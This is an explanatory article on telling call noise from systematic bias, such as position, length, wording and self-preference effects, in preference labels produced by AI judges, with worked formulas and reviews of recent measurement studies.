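# Telling random error from systematic bias in AI-generated preference labels

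## Preference labels, AI judges and two kinds of error

A preference label is a judgment of which of two responses to a prompt is better. Companies that build chatbots collect these labels because most chatbot requests, such as those for a cover letter or an explanation of inflation, have no single correct answer, and comparing two responses is far easier than describing a perfect one. People used to make these comparisons, but language models now do much of this work. A model used this way is called an AI judge, though researchers mostly use the term "LLM-as-a-judge".

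AI judges make both random and systematic errors. With random error, the model may reverse its verdict when it is given the same question again. With systematic error, the model has a bias that persists across runs, such as favouring the first response in its input or the longer one. It isn't possible to tell from a single verdict which kind of error produced it. Extra runs help with random error but don't reduce systematic error.

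### From a prompt to a label

A preference label records a judge's verdict on two responses to the same prompt. The judge can be a person or a language model. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) set up a website where visitors type a question, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The models' names appear only after the vote. The site gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the question, both answers and written instructions to name the better answer or declare a tie. Its verdicts matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other, and much of the later practice relies on that result.

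A judge can also score each response separately, usually from 1 to 10, and the preference label then goes to the response with the higher score. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of models (ten models make 45 pairs), while separate scores may miss small differences between responses and may shift when the judge model changes.

The two procedures can also give different results on whether one answer is better than the other. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran both on 29 questions, each with two strong answers, using two small OpenAI models as judges. The two answers' average marks differed by 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither overall difference was statistically significant. The same models still picked winners in head-to-head comparison. A forced choice makes a near-tie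 look like a real preference, and the label in the dataset doesn't show how close the judgment was.

Developers use many preference labels to train chatbots. They can fit a network called a reward model to the labels so that it scores the winning response in each pair higher, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot itself, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveys a large body of work in which language models label responses for helpfulness and filter training data, largely because human assessment is expensive. A systematic bias in the labels can pass into the trained model.

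Other verdicts go into benchmarks. Ayyagari (2026) describes three common ones in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. In Arena-Hard, a judge compares the candidate model's answer to each of 500 prompts with the answer of one fixed older model, a version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 does the same with 805 prompts, and the candidate's score is its share of wins. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. Ayyagari observes that researchers treat a gain of about a point on such a leaderboard as a finding and almost never publish an error bar for the judge.

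### Two judges with the same average

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show that two judges with the same totals can behave very differently. Both judges compare the same pair of responses under many equivalent wordings of the instructions, and each chooses response 1 half the time. The first judge is equally likely to choose 1 or 2 under every wording. The second always chooses 1 under half the wordings and always chooses 2 under the rest.

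Suppose there are twenty wordings and ten calls for each, where a call is one run of the judge on one exact input. The coin-flip judge and the fixed judge both pick response 1 in about 100 of their 200 verdicts. But for each wording, the coin-flip judge picks it roughly five times out of ten, while the fixed judge picks it either all ten times or never.

Suppose response 1 is actually better. Both judges are wrong half the time overall, but a developer usually labels a whole dataset with one set of instructions, so the two judges' errors look different in practice. If the developer asks the coin-flip judge a few times, the verdicts split. Averaging them doesn't identify the better response, but the even split shows that the judge can't distinguish the two. The fixed judge gives the same verdict however many times it is asked, and whether that verdict is right depends on how the developer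 worded the instructions.

The coin-flip judge's variation is call noise, meaning the verdict changes even when the input is exactly the same. The fixed judge has a wording effect, which is a little harder to classify. Its errors would scatter like coin flips if every call used a newly drawn wording, so whether an error looks random depends on what varies between calls. Here, an error counts as systematic if it has a consistent direction and remains after averaging over many calls. A wording effect is therefore systematic for anyone who uses only one set of instructions.

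AI judges make both random and systematic errors. Yagubyan identifies four layers of unreliability: random variation within one judge, consistent biases such as favouring the first position, sensitivity to wording and settings, and disagreement between different judge models.

### Four tests

Researchers tell the kinds of error apart by changing one thing and keeping everything else the same. The simplest test is to repeat the call with the same prompt, responses, order, instructions and settings, so that any change in the verdict is call noise.

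The swap test gives the judge the same instructions and responses but reverses the order of the responses. If the verdict follows the position instead of the response, the judge has a position bias. Zheng and colleagues give a case in which GPT-4 preferred an answer by GPT-3.5 to one by Vicuna, an open model, when GPT-3.5's answer came first, but preferred Vicuna's when that came first.

Rewording leaves the responses and their order alone and phrases the instructions in an equivalent way, which brings out the wording effect.

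The remaining test is to edit a response, changing a feature that shouldn't matter while keeping the substance, prompt and instructions the same. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased copy in front of the original, so that a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge that prefers the padded version shows verbosity bias, a preference for length beyond what quality warrants. Edits could in principle also expose self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour responses that it or its model family wrote. But the same researchers concede that it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and once quality changes, the test no longer isolates self-preference.

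Published protocols do not always separate random error from position bias. In Yagubyan's main experiment, each judge compared each pair 50 times, with the two responses in random order in each run, so a verdict could change by chance or because of position. The headline result, that on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common one, combines both effects. Testing for position bias by swapping the order once has the opposite problem, because the two verdicts can differ by chance alone. Separating the two effects takes several calls in each order and a little arithmetic.

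### Wrong compared with what?

Repeating, swapping and rewording can show that verdicts change, but not which verdict is right. To find that out, a researcher needs a reference label to check the verdict against, such as a human majority vote or a known correct solution.

A program that always picks the longer response gives the same verdict on every repeat, in both orders and under any wording, so it passes three of the four tests. Whether its choices are errors depends on whether the longer responses in the dataset are better, and on who decides that. If the reference is correct solutions to maths problems, the program is wrong whenever the longer solution is the incorrect one. If the reference is the votes of people who like long answers, much of its lean towards length no longer counts as error. The edit test also relies on a reference, though an unstated one, because the researcher has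 assumed that the padded list is no better than the original.

In a less artificial case from 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge two weaker models' answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 judgments, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct. It must therefore have failed in both orders on at least four questions, and a swap test would have found nothing wrong there. GPT-4 could solve one elementary problem when the researchers posed it separately, but got it wrong as a judge because the answers in front of it were misleading. When they included a reference solution in the input, the failures fell from 14 to 3. Current models are much stronger at mathematics, but a swap test still can't detect an error that a judge makes in both orders.

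It also helps explain why the same researchers left worked examples out of GPT-4's instructions by default, even though adding three raised its consistency under swapping from 65.0% to 77.5%. They did so partly because of cost and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

When a task has no correct solution, people usually compare an AI judge's labels with human opinion, which has errors of its own. If two people agree only about four times in five, some of the judge's apparent mistakes, measured against a single human vote, are the human's mistakes.

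### Temperature, and why zero is not quite enough

Most call noise comes from a setting. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token $i$ in its vocabulary it computes a number $z_i$, called a logit, and samples the next token with probability

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose a verdict comes down to the tokens "A" and "B", and the logit of "A" is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1 the model outputs "A" 73% of the time, at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and at 0.2 more than 99%. At zero, where the formula itself breaks down, the software simply takes the likeliest token.

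Lowering a judge's temperature in this way makes it more repeatable but not more correct. For example, a judge might pick response 1 with a probability of 60% under one wording and 40% under another at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the same logits give 98% and 2%. The judge was close to a coin flip and is now close to the fixed judge. Its choice depends almost entirely on the wording, an effect that call noise had partly masked. Feng and colleagues derive this mechanism.

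Even at temperature zero, call noise usually persists on a hosted model, one that runs on a provider's servers. The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, explains how this changes a user's results. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware divides up long sums, which changes the order of the additions. The logits for one person's request therefore shift slightly with the number of other people using the service at that moment. The same batch gives the same result every time, because the computation that produces a model's output doesn't depend on which processor finishes first.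 For this reason, He rejects the more popular explanation that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

He tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model returned 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After He rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix made inference slower, and a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. The open-source server program SGLang builds on that work to offer deterministic inference, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

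The drift is also visible to API users. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the probabilities it returned fluctuated around an average. They name batching and the routing of successive requests to different processors as causes.

Such small shifts matter when the leading tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation on several processors and batch sizes and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. So at temperature zero, call noise should occur mostly in close comparisons. Runs also have more places to diverge when the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and Feng and colleagues found that such reasoning increased call variation.

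The noise that remains at temperature zero varies a good deal between AI judges. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times per item at that setting, all on Google's cloud platform. On Arena-Hard, the share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Batching is the likely cause, but the experiment did not isolate it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has long warned developers that a temperature of 0.0 does not give fully deterministic results. According to its *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything other than the default. Anyone who uses one of these models as a judge therefore can't lower the temperature to reduce call noise and has to measure that noise by repeating calls.

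## How repeating and swapping separate chance from bias

A verdict can change after a swap because of position bias or random variation between calls. Researchers can isolate position bias by comparing how often verdicts change after a swap with how often they change when the order stays the same.

### The basic calculation

For one pair of responses and one set of instructions, let $p$ be the probability that the judge picks response 1 when response 1 comes first, and $q$ the probability that it picks response 1 when response 1 comes second. A judge with no position bias has $p = q$.

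Two calls in the same order disagree when one picks response 1 and the other picks response 2. This can happen in two ways, so the probability is $2p(1-p)$ with response 1 first and $2q(1-q)$ with response 1 second. Averaging over the two orders gives the repeat disagreement:

$$\text{repeat disagreement} = p(1-p) + q(1-q)$$

Two calls in opposite orders disagree if response 1 wins from first place and loses from second, or the reverse. That gives the swap disagreement:

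$$\text{swap disagreement} = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves only the effect of position:

$$\text{swap disagreement} - \text{repeat disagreement} = p^2 - 2pq + q^2 = (p-q)^2$$

Suppose $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$. The repeat disagreement is 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33, the swap disagreement is 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42, and the difference is 0.09, which equals $(p - q)^2$. Someone who ran only the swap test would find that 42% of verdicts changed and might attribute that to position bias, although most of it is call noise. A judge with $p = q = 0.7$ also has a swap disagreement of 0.42 but has no position bias.

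Researchers often report the raw swap rate anyway. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three models judge 1,120 pairs of answers once in each order, and equated the share of inconsistent verdicts with positional bias. That share was 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for a small Qwen model and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The Llama figure shows a position effect, because with two possible verdicts, chance alone can't make two calls disagree more than half the time (two-thirds if the judge can also declare a tie). The Gemini figure is ambiguous, because a judge with no position bias that picked the same response 85% of the time would produce about the same number.

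*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) also counts a flip from one verdict in each order, and finds that judges are less accurate on pairs where their verdict flips. It uses JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one response of each pair is known to be correct. Across four judges, the verdict in the original order matched the reference on 60–69% of the pairs that did not flip and on 47–51% of those that did. This drop can't show whether noise or position caused the flips. When the two verdicts on a pair name different responses, exactly one is right, so accuracy on flipping pairs must average 50% over the two orders in either case.

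Repeating a comparison without swapping the answers cannot reveal position bias, because repeats in one order estimate $p$ very well but give no information about $q$. Ayyagari ran the main comparisons in one fixed order, with the reference answer first and the candidate second, and notes that a position preference would not average out and could shift the candidates' win rates.

A researcher therefore needs at least two calls in each order. Suppose the example judge picks response 1 in both calls when it comes first and in one of two calls when it comes second, which is the judge's most likely result. The two calls agree in the first order and disagree in the second, so the average disagreement rate within orders is 0.5. Two of the four possible comparisons across orders disagree, so that rate is also 0.5. The estimated position effect for this pair of responses is the difference between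 the two rates, which is zero, though the true value is 0.09. Estimates from single pairs are this crude, and some are negative, so the method only becomes useful when a researcher averages over many pairs.

### Adding the wording

Feng and colleagues extend the same idea to the wording of the instructions. They combine each of $K$ equivalent wordings with both orders and run the judge $R$ times on every combination. Total disagreement is then the probability that two calls give different verdicts when each call draws its wording and order at random. It splits exactly into four parts:

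$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{wording}} + U_{\text{order}} + U_{\text{interaction}} + U_{\text{call}}$$

Their version allows for ties and for output that the researchers' program can't read as a verdict. With only two possible verdicts, the definitions depend on only one number, the share of calls that pick response 1. The table gives these simpler definitions with three worked cases. The first case uses one wording and the shares from the example above (0.9 with response 1 first, 0.6 with it second). The other two add a second wording.

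| Component | Definition with two possible verdicts | One wording (0.9, 0.6) | Second wording (0.5, 0.4) | Second wording (0.6, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Average each wording's share over the two orders, then take twice the mean squared distance from the overall share | 0 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Order | Average each order's share over the wordings, then take twice the mean squared distance from the overall share | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0 |
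| Interaction | Twice the mean squared remainder, after removing the wording and order effects from each combination | 0 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| Call noise | Mean probability that two calls with the same wording and order disagree | 0.330 | 0.410 | 0.330 |
| Total | Probability that two calls disagree when wording and order are random | 0.375 | 0.480 | 0.375 |

In the first case the order component is 0.045, half of the 0.09 from the basic calculation. Two calls with random orders share an order half the time, so the total disagreement of 0.375 is midway between the repeat disagreement of 0.33 and the swap disagreement of 0.42. Shuffling the order on every run, as Yagubyan did, measures this total. The example judge would then pick response 1 in 75% of runs, as would a judge with no position bias and $p = q = 0.75$.

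The last column shows why the interaction needs its own term. The judge favours the first position under one wording and the second position equally strongly under the other. The position effect therefore averages to zero across the two wordings, but a developer who labels a dataset with only one of them still gets the full bias.

In the previous section's example, lowering the temperature moved a judge's shares under two wordings from 60% and 40% to 98% and 2%. In the split, call noise falls from 0.48 to about 0.03 and the wording component rises from 0.02 to about 0.47, while the total stays at 0.5.

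### Why few repeats create false wording effects

The definitions above use true probabilities, which a researcher has to estimate from only a handful of calls. Suppose 24 wordings have the same effect on a judge. With two calls in each order, every wording gets four verdicts, and by chance some wordings will get four for response 1 while others get two. If the researcher puts these observed shares straight into the formula, the differences between wordings look like a wording effect.

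The size of the error follows from the usual rule that the variance of an average shrinks with the number of calls. In one combination of wording and order, chance adds the call noise divided by $R$ to the expected squared distance. Averaging two orders halves this, and measuring from the mean of $K$ wordings instead of the true value removes a further $1/K$. The wording component therefore comes out too large by

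$$\frac{K-1}{2KR} \times U_{\text{call}}$$

With 24 wordings, two repeats and call noise of 0.33, that is about 0.079, larger than any real wording or order effect in the table. Using more wordings doesn't help, because $(K-1)/K$ only gets closer to one. More repeats help slowly, and sixteen would still leave about 0.01.

The raw swap test has the same fault in its most extreme form, because it makes only one call in each order. Estimating $p$ and $q$ from $R$ calls each and squaring the difference overestimates $(p-q)^2$, on average, by the repeat disagreement divided by $R$. When $R = 1$, the squared difference is 1 if the verdict flips and 0 if it doesn't, so its average is the swap disagreement, which is 0.09 + 0.33 = 0.42 in the example.

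The excess arises because squaring an observed share compares every call with every call in the same combination, including itself, and a call always agrees with itself. With two repeats, two of the four comparisons are guaranteed matches, so a judge that flips a fair coin appears to agree with itself 75% of the time instead of the true 50%. Comparisons between different wordings contain no guaranteed matches, so agreement within a wording looks higher than agreement across wordings, even when the wordings are interchangeable.

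Feng and colleagues correct the same-combination estimate by counting only pairs of distinct calls. That estimate and all the components are then right on average with as few as two repeats. Feng and colleagues show that in a balanced design like theirs, this gives the same result as a standard correction from the analysis of variance.

They tested it with a control in which the "different" wordings were identical byte for byte, so the true wording effect was zero. With two repeats, the uncorrected estimate for a Qwen judge was 0.0406 and the corrected estimate was −0.0053. A squared distance can't be negative, but an estimate that is right on average must sometimes fall below zero when the true value is zero, and the researchers keep these negative values instead of rounding them up. In a separate check, the correction cut the average discrepancy per pair between two-repeat estimates and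 an independent set of 16 repeats from 0.0365 to 0.0160.

The correction can change which judge looks better. On 50 pairs with six wordings and four repeats, a Qwen judge had a larger uncorrected wording effect than a Gemma 3 judge (0.025 against 0.019). After correction, Qwen's was smaller (0.005 against 0.018), because much of its apparent wording effect had been random variation between repeated calls. The reversal is solid for those 50 pairs but less certain for another set, because the interval that allows for a different choice of pairs just reaches zero.

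An estimate that is right on average can still be imprecise. Feng and colleagues prove that the smallest detectable wording effect shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/(R\sqrt{NK})$, where $N$ is the number of pairs, $K$ the number of wordings and $R$ the number of repeats. Doubling the repeats roughly halves it, while doubling the pairs or the wordings cuts it by about 30%. With 40 pairs, 48 wordings and four repeats (15,360 calls), their test is guaranteed to detect an average wording effect of 0.0226 or more at least 95% of the time, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

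All of this assumes that calls are independent. Calls to hosted models may not be fully independent, since Chauvin and colleagues recorded drift in GPT-4.1's probabilities. If a researcher ran every call for one wording in the morning and every call for another in the evening, a change in the service between those times would look like an effect of the wording. Shuffling the calls should spread any drift evenly over the wordings.

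### Error against a reference label

Everything so far concerns whether verdicts change. To see how far they are wrong, Feng and colleagues bring in a reference label and split the squared error. Let $V$ be the shares of verdicts for each response in a batch of calls, $\bar{p}$ the judge's long-run average of those shares, and $y$ the reference label in the same form, with 1 for the correct response and 0 for the other. Then

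$$\mathbb{E}\|V - y\|^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|V - \bar{p}\|^2}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\|\bar{p} - y\|^2}_{\text{distance from the reference}}$$

When the example judge sees the responses in random order, $\bar{p}$ is 0.75 for response 1 and 0.25 for response 2. The variance of a single call is 0.375, the same as the total disagreement. The distance is 0.125 if response 1 is correct and 1.125 if response 2 is correct. With four calls, two in each order, the variance falls to 0.0825 and the distance stays the same.

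Only the distance depends on $y$, so a researcher can estimate the variance without a reference label.

Suppose the judge has a constant lean towards length, and response 1 is longer but worse. Without the lean, the judge would pick response 1 40% of the time in either order. With it, the judge picks response 1 70% of the time in either order. Repeat disagreement and swap disagreement are both 0.42, so the estimated position effect is zero. Rewording doesn't reveal the lean either if it is the same under every wording. The variance of a single call falls from 0.48 to 0.42, so the judge looks slightly more consistent, while the distance rises from 0.32 to 0.98. If the lean were strong enough that the judge always picked the longer response, the variance would be zero and the distance would be 2, its maximum.

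The harm from the lean therefore shows up only in the distance from the reference. Repeating and swapping can't detect it, because a judge that correctly preferred a better response 70% of the time would produce the same pattern of verdicts.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured a bias that a reliability statistic did not detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists, and Zhu had built the answers so that the correct verdict on every item was known. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, the judge accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all its errors were false acceptances. Yet KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the items in a test rank the things tested, was almost the same for the judge's verdicts (0.5223) as for the correct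 ones (0.5231).

That near-match is partly luck. Zhu calculates that the same number of errors scattered independently would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors happened to cluster in a way that raised it again. The general point doesn't depend on this coincidence, because a statistic computed from one judge under one set of instructions provides nothing to compare the judge with.

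However, variance and distance don't correspond exactly to noise and bias. A judge that flips a fair coin has a distance of 0.5 even though it favours neither response, because its average is far from a firm correct verdict. Low variance doesn't guarantee good labels either. Feng and colleagues work through a judge that picks the correct response 60% of the time on average and votes four times, twice in each order. Without position bias, its variance is 0.12, and at least three of the four votes are correct 47.5% of the time. If the judge instead picks the correct response always in one order and 20% of the time in the other, the variance drops to 0.04, but the chance of at least three correct votes also drops, to 36%. The distance is 0.32 in both cases.

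The wording effect is part of the variance if the developer draws a new wording for every call. If the developer uses one wording throughout, the effect is part of the distance, because $\bar{p}$ is then the average for that wording.

### Judge offsets and position parameters

Other researchers divide up the error differently. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, start from generalizability theory, a branch of educational testing that traces the variation in exam scores to pupils, questions and markers. Their judges give scores instead of choosing between two responses. For a given chatbot, the score from judge $\ell$ for answer $j$ to question $i$ is

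$$X_{ij\ell} = \mu + a_i + g_{ij} + b_\ell + e_{ij\ell}$$

where $\mu$ is the average score that the whole panel of judges would give, $a_i$ reflects the difficulty of the question, $g_{ij}$ the luck of one generated answer, $b_\ell$ how lenient or strict the judge is, and $e_{ij\ell}$ whatever remains. If a researcher uses $n$ questions, $m$ answers to each and $J$ judges from a panel of $M$, the variance of the chatbot's average score is

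$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nmJ} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{J}\cdot\frac{M-J}{M-1}$$

Adding questions shrinks every term except the last, the judge term. When one judge scored one GPT-5.2 answer to each of MT-Bench's 80 questions, the judge term was 0.339 and the other three totaled about 0.016. Doubling the number of questions would halve the 0.016 but not change the 0.339. As a remedy, the paper proposes rotating the judges in a panel.

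The model defines a judge's bias relative to the panel, though, and the researchers say that any bias the panel shares goes into $\mu$. If all five judges overrated long answers by half a point, a chatbot that always writes long answers would score half a point too high, and every judge's offset would stay the same. If only one judge did so, that judge's offset would rise by 0.4 and the others would fall by 0.1.

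The remainder $e$ also contains more than call noise. The researchers have only one score per judge for each answer, so if a judge is consistently harsh on one kind of question, that harshness becomes part of $e$ and the formula treats it as random. Because the judges see one answer at a time, there is no order effect to estimate.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, do model order. They give each pair of responses a preference strength $\theta$ and each judge a position bias $\beta$ that is the same for every pair. The log-odds that the judge picks response 1 over response 2 are $\ell_1 = 2\theta + 2\beta$ when response 1 comes first and $\ell_2 = 2\theta - 2\beta$ when it comes second, so

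$$\theta = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{4}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ell_1 - \ell_2}{4}$$

For the judge with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$, this gives $\theta = 0.65$ and $\beta = 0.45$. Calls in a single order determine only the sum of $\theta$ and $\beta$, which is the same difficulty as Ayyagari's.

With a constant $\beta$, position should matter most in close comparisons. At $\beta = 0.45$, a judge comparing two evenly matched responses picks response 1 about 71% of the time when it comes first and 29% when it comes second. If response 1 already wins more than 98% of the time in both orders, the same bias shifts its chances by about one percentage point. A swap test on pairs with a clear winner could therefore miss a bias that decides many close comparisons.

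Judges return verdicts, not log-odds, and Zhang and colleagues collect only one call in each order. They can still measure position bias without repeats by using the direction of the flips. The example judge has a 0.36 probability of choosing the first position in both orders and a 0.06 probability of choosing the second position in both. Call noise alone would make these outcomes equally likely. Under this model, the ratio between them is $e^{4\beta}$, here 6, however good the responses are, so the imbalance over many pairs measures $\beta$.

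This works only if $\beta$ is roughly the same for every pair. A judge that favored the first position on half the pairs and the second on the other half could flip equally often in each direction, and the estimate of $\beta$ would be close to zero. Comparing swap and repeat disagreement would still detect the effect, because $(p-q)^2$ is never negative and so can't cancel across pairs.

Raw flips and a directional estimate measure different things. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, reports both for eight AI judges. GPT-5.4 was the only judge whose estimated lean was statistically indistinguishable from zero in both test conditions. Most of the others leaned towards the version labelled B.

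Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated comparisons for which they had set the true biases. For a judge with no position bias, the estimate settled at 0.01. For a judge with a $\beta$ of 2.0, it settled at 1.40, which they describe as consistent with the design. This estimate has the right direction but is 30% too small, possibly because the method approximates the full Bayesian calculation for speed.

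The researchers acknowledge that their model leaves out length. They suggest adding it in the same way as position, as a feature whose sign reverses when the responses swap places. That would not capture an ordinary bias towards longer responses. If response 1 is longer, it stays longer after the swap, so the bias raises its log-odds in both orders and is included in $\theta$, where it cannot be distinguished from quality. Separating the two requires a reference label or an edit that changes only a response's length.

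## Asking the same question again

Most researchers who have repeated an AI judge's calls did so five times or fewer. In June 2026, Yagubyan repeated them 50 times per question. The 29 questions covered ten categories, including coding, maths, role play and ethics, and each had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair at the default temperature of 1.0 and could choose either answer or a tie.

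Yagubyan's "flip rate" is the fraction of verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, or 13.6% overall. The medians were only 4% and 6%, but each judge's rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions (28%). The highest rate was 56%, on a question where the most common verdict was a tie, with 44% of the votes. A rate above 50% is possible only because ties count as a third verdict.

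Yagubyan then repeated the comparisons ten times per question at temperature zero. The average minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven questions and split evenly on one of them. Yagubyan suggests that rounding and batching on the provider's servers caused the remaining changes.

### Chance or position?

Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between calls, so the 50 calls on a question were not identical. A judge with no call noise that always picked the first answer would therefore split its votes roughly evenly, and over 50 calls the answer with fewer votes would get 44% of them on average. The same is true of a judge that flipped a coin. GPT-4o-mini had a minority share of 44% or 46% on four questions, which account for nearly half of its 13.3% average. We can't tell from the published rates whether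 chance or position produced those four results.

Position could also explain the changes at temperature zero, assuming that Yagubyan shuffled the order there too. With ten calls, a question decided purely by position has an average minority share of 38%. Seven such questions out of 29 would give an overall average of 9.1%, close to GPT-4.1-mini's 7.9%. The servers are also a plausible cause, because Ayyagari kept the order fixed at temperature zero and still measured repeat disagreement of up to 9.7%.

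All this assumes that Yagubyan converted each verdict from a position back to an answer before counting, which the paper does not state. In its table on position bias, "A" means the answer shown first, but in its discussion of limitations "A" means GPT-4o-mini's answer. If the counts were of positions, a judge that preferred the same answer every time would appear to give a different verdict on about half its calls. A minority share of zero would mean that the judge chose the same position 50 times, whatever answer was there. The per-question results list 11 zeros for GPT-4o-mini and 14 for GPT-4.1-mini (the summary table gives 8 and 10). On most of these questions the judge chose A every time, but on a few it chose B every time. It seems unlikely that a judge would always choose the first position on one question and always the second on another, so "A" in these results probably means GPT-4o-mini's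 answer.

If so, the study provides no evidence of position bias. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was A on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first position. Under the more likely meaning of "A", the judge favoured its own answers over GPT-4o's, perhaps from self-preference or perhaps because they were better. GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote neither answer, also leaned towards GPT-4o-mini's, by 17 questions to 9 with three ties. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini's answer may always have come first, despite the stated design. The 13.6% would then be entirely call noise, but nobody could tell a preference for the first position from a preference for GPT-4o-mini's answers.

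### How often a rerun changes the verdict

Yagubyan takes the minority share to mean that about one in seven verdicts would change on a rerun. That understates it, because the first run could itself have returned the minority verdict. On a question with two possible verdicts and a minority share of $m$, the formula from the previous section becomes

$$\text{repeat disagreement} = 2m(1-m)$$

If every question had a minority share of 13.6%, a rerun would change 2 × 0.136 × 0.864 = 23.5% of verdicts. If the judge instead flipped a coin on 27.2% of the questions and never changed its verdict on the others, the average minority share would still be 13.6%, but a rerun would change only half of the verdicts on the coin-flip questions, or 13.6% of the total. Any other distribution with this average gives a rate between these two. Applying the formula to Yagubyan's per-question rates gives about 18%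 for each judge. Because the order varied, this is the total disagreement of the previous section, which includes any position effect.

The minority share also depends on the number of calls. A judge that flips a fair coin has an average minority share of 31% over five calls, 38% over ten and 44% over fifty, because smaller samples tend to split less evenly. Yagubyan compared 50 calls at a temperature of 1.0 with ten calls at zero, so part of the apparent improvement on close questions comes from the smaller sample. Repeat disagreement doesn't have this problem if researchers calculate it from pairs of distinct calls, as Ayyagari did.

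### How many votes settle a question

Yagubyan also simulated taking fewer votes, by drawing them at random from the 50 and checking how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single vote matched 86.6% of the time. About three votes were enough for 90%, eleven for 95% and twenty for 97%.

If the noise were spread evenly, with a minority share of 13.6% on every question, the majority of three votes would match the usual winner about 95% of the time, and the majority of five about 98%. The real curve rises much more slowly because extra votes don't help on questions the judge already answers consistently and help very little on those it splits almost evenly. At a minority share of 46%, eleven votes find the usual winner only about 61% of the time. On the 15 questions with an average minority share of at least 10%, Yagubyan needed 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 weren't enough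 for 95%. It therefore makes sense to screen every question with five to ten votes and collect 20 to 50 on the borderline ones.

The curve's target, though, is the judge's own majority verdict, not a reference label. Yagubyan calculates that a 100-question benchmark with one vote per question would contain 13.6 "incorrect" outcomes, meaning outcomes that differ from the judge's usual verdict, which may itself be wrong. On a question that splits 27 to 23, another 50 calls could easily produce the opposite majority.

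### The flipping-noise model

Researchers had already tried to correct for call noise in 2024. Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, assumed that a judge has an underlying verdict on each pair and that each call reverses it with probability $f$, which they called flipping noise. Let $a$ be the share of underlying verdicts that match the human label. A call matches the label if the underlying verdict is right and survives, or if it is wrong and gets reversed, so

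$$a_{\text{observed}} = a(1-f) + (1-a)f \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{a_{\text{observed}} - f}{1-2f}$$

With an observed accuracy of 68% and $f$ = 5%, the corrected accuracy is 70%. Wei and colleagues made this correction separately for pairs with the human-preferred response first and pairs with it second, and measured position bias as the difference between the two corrected accuracies. They measured length bias the same way, separating pairs where people preferred the longer response from the rest.

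To estimate $f$, they ran each judge five times in each order. On two datasets of human preferences, GPT-4o's self-consistency ($1-f$) was about 97% at temperature zero and between 91% and 95% at 0.7. The share of pairs on which it agreed with the human label in both orders hardly changed with temperature, going from 66.5% to 65.7% for summaries and from 57.3% to 57.7% for helpfulness.

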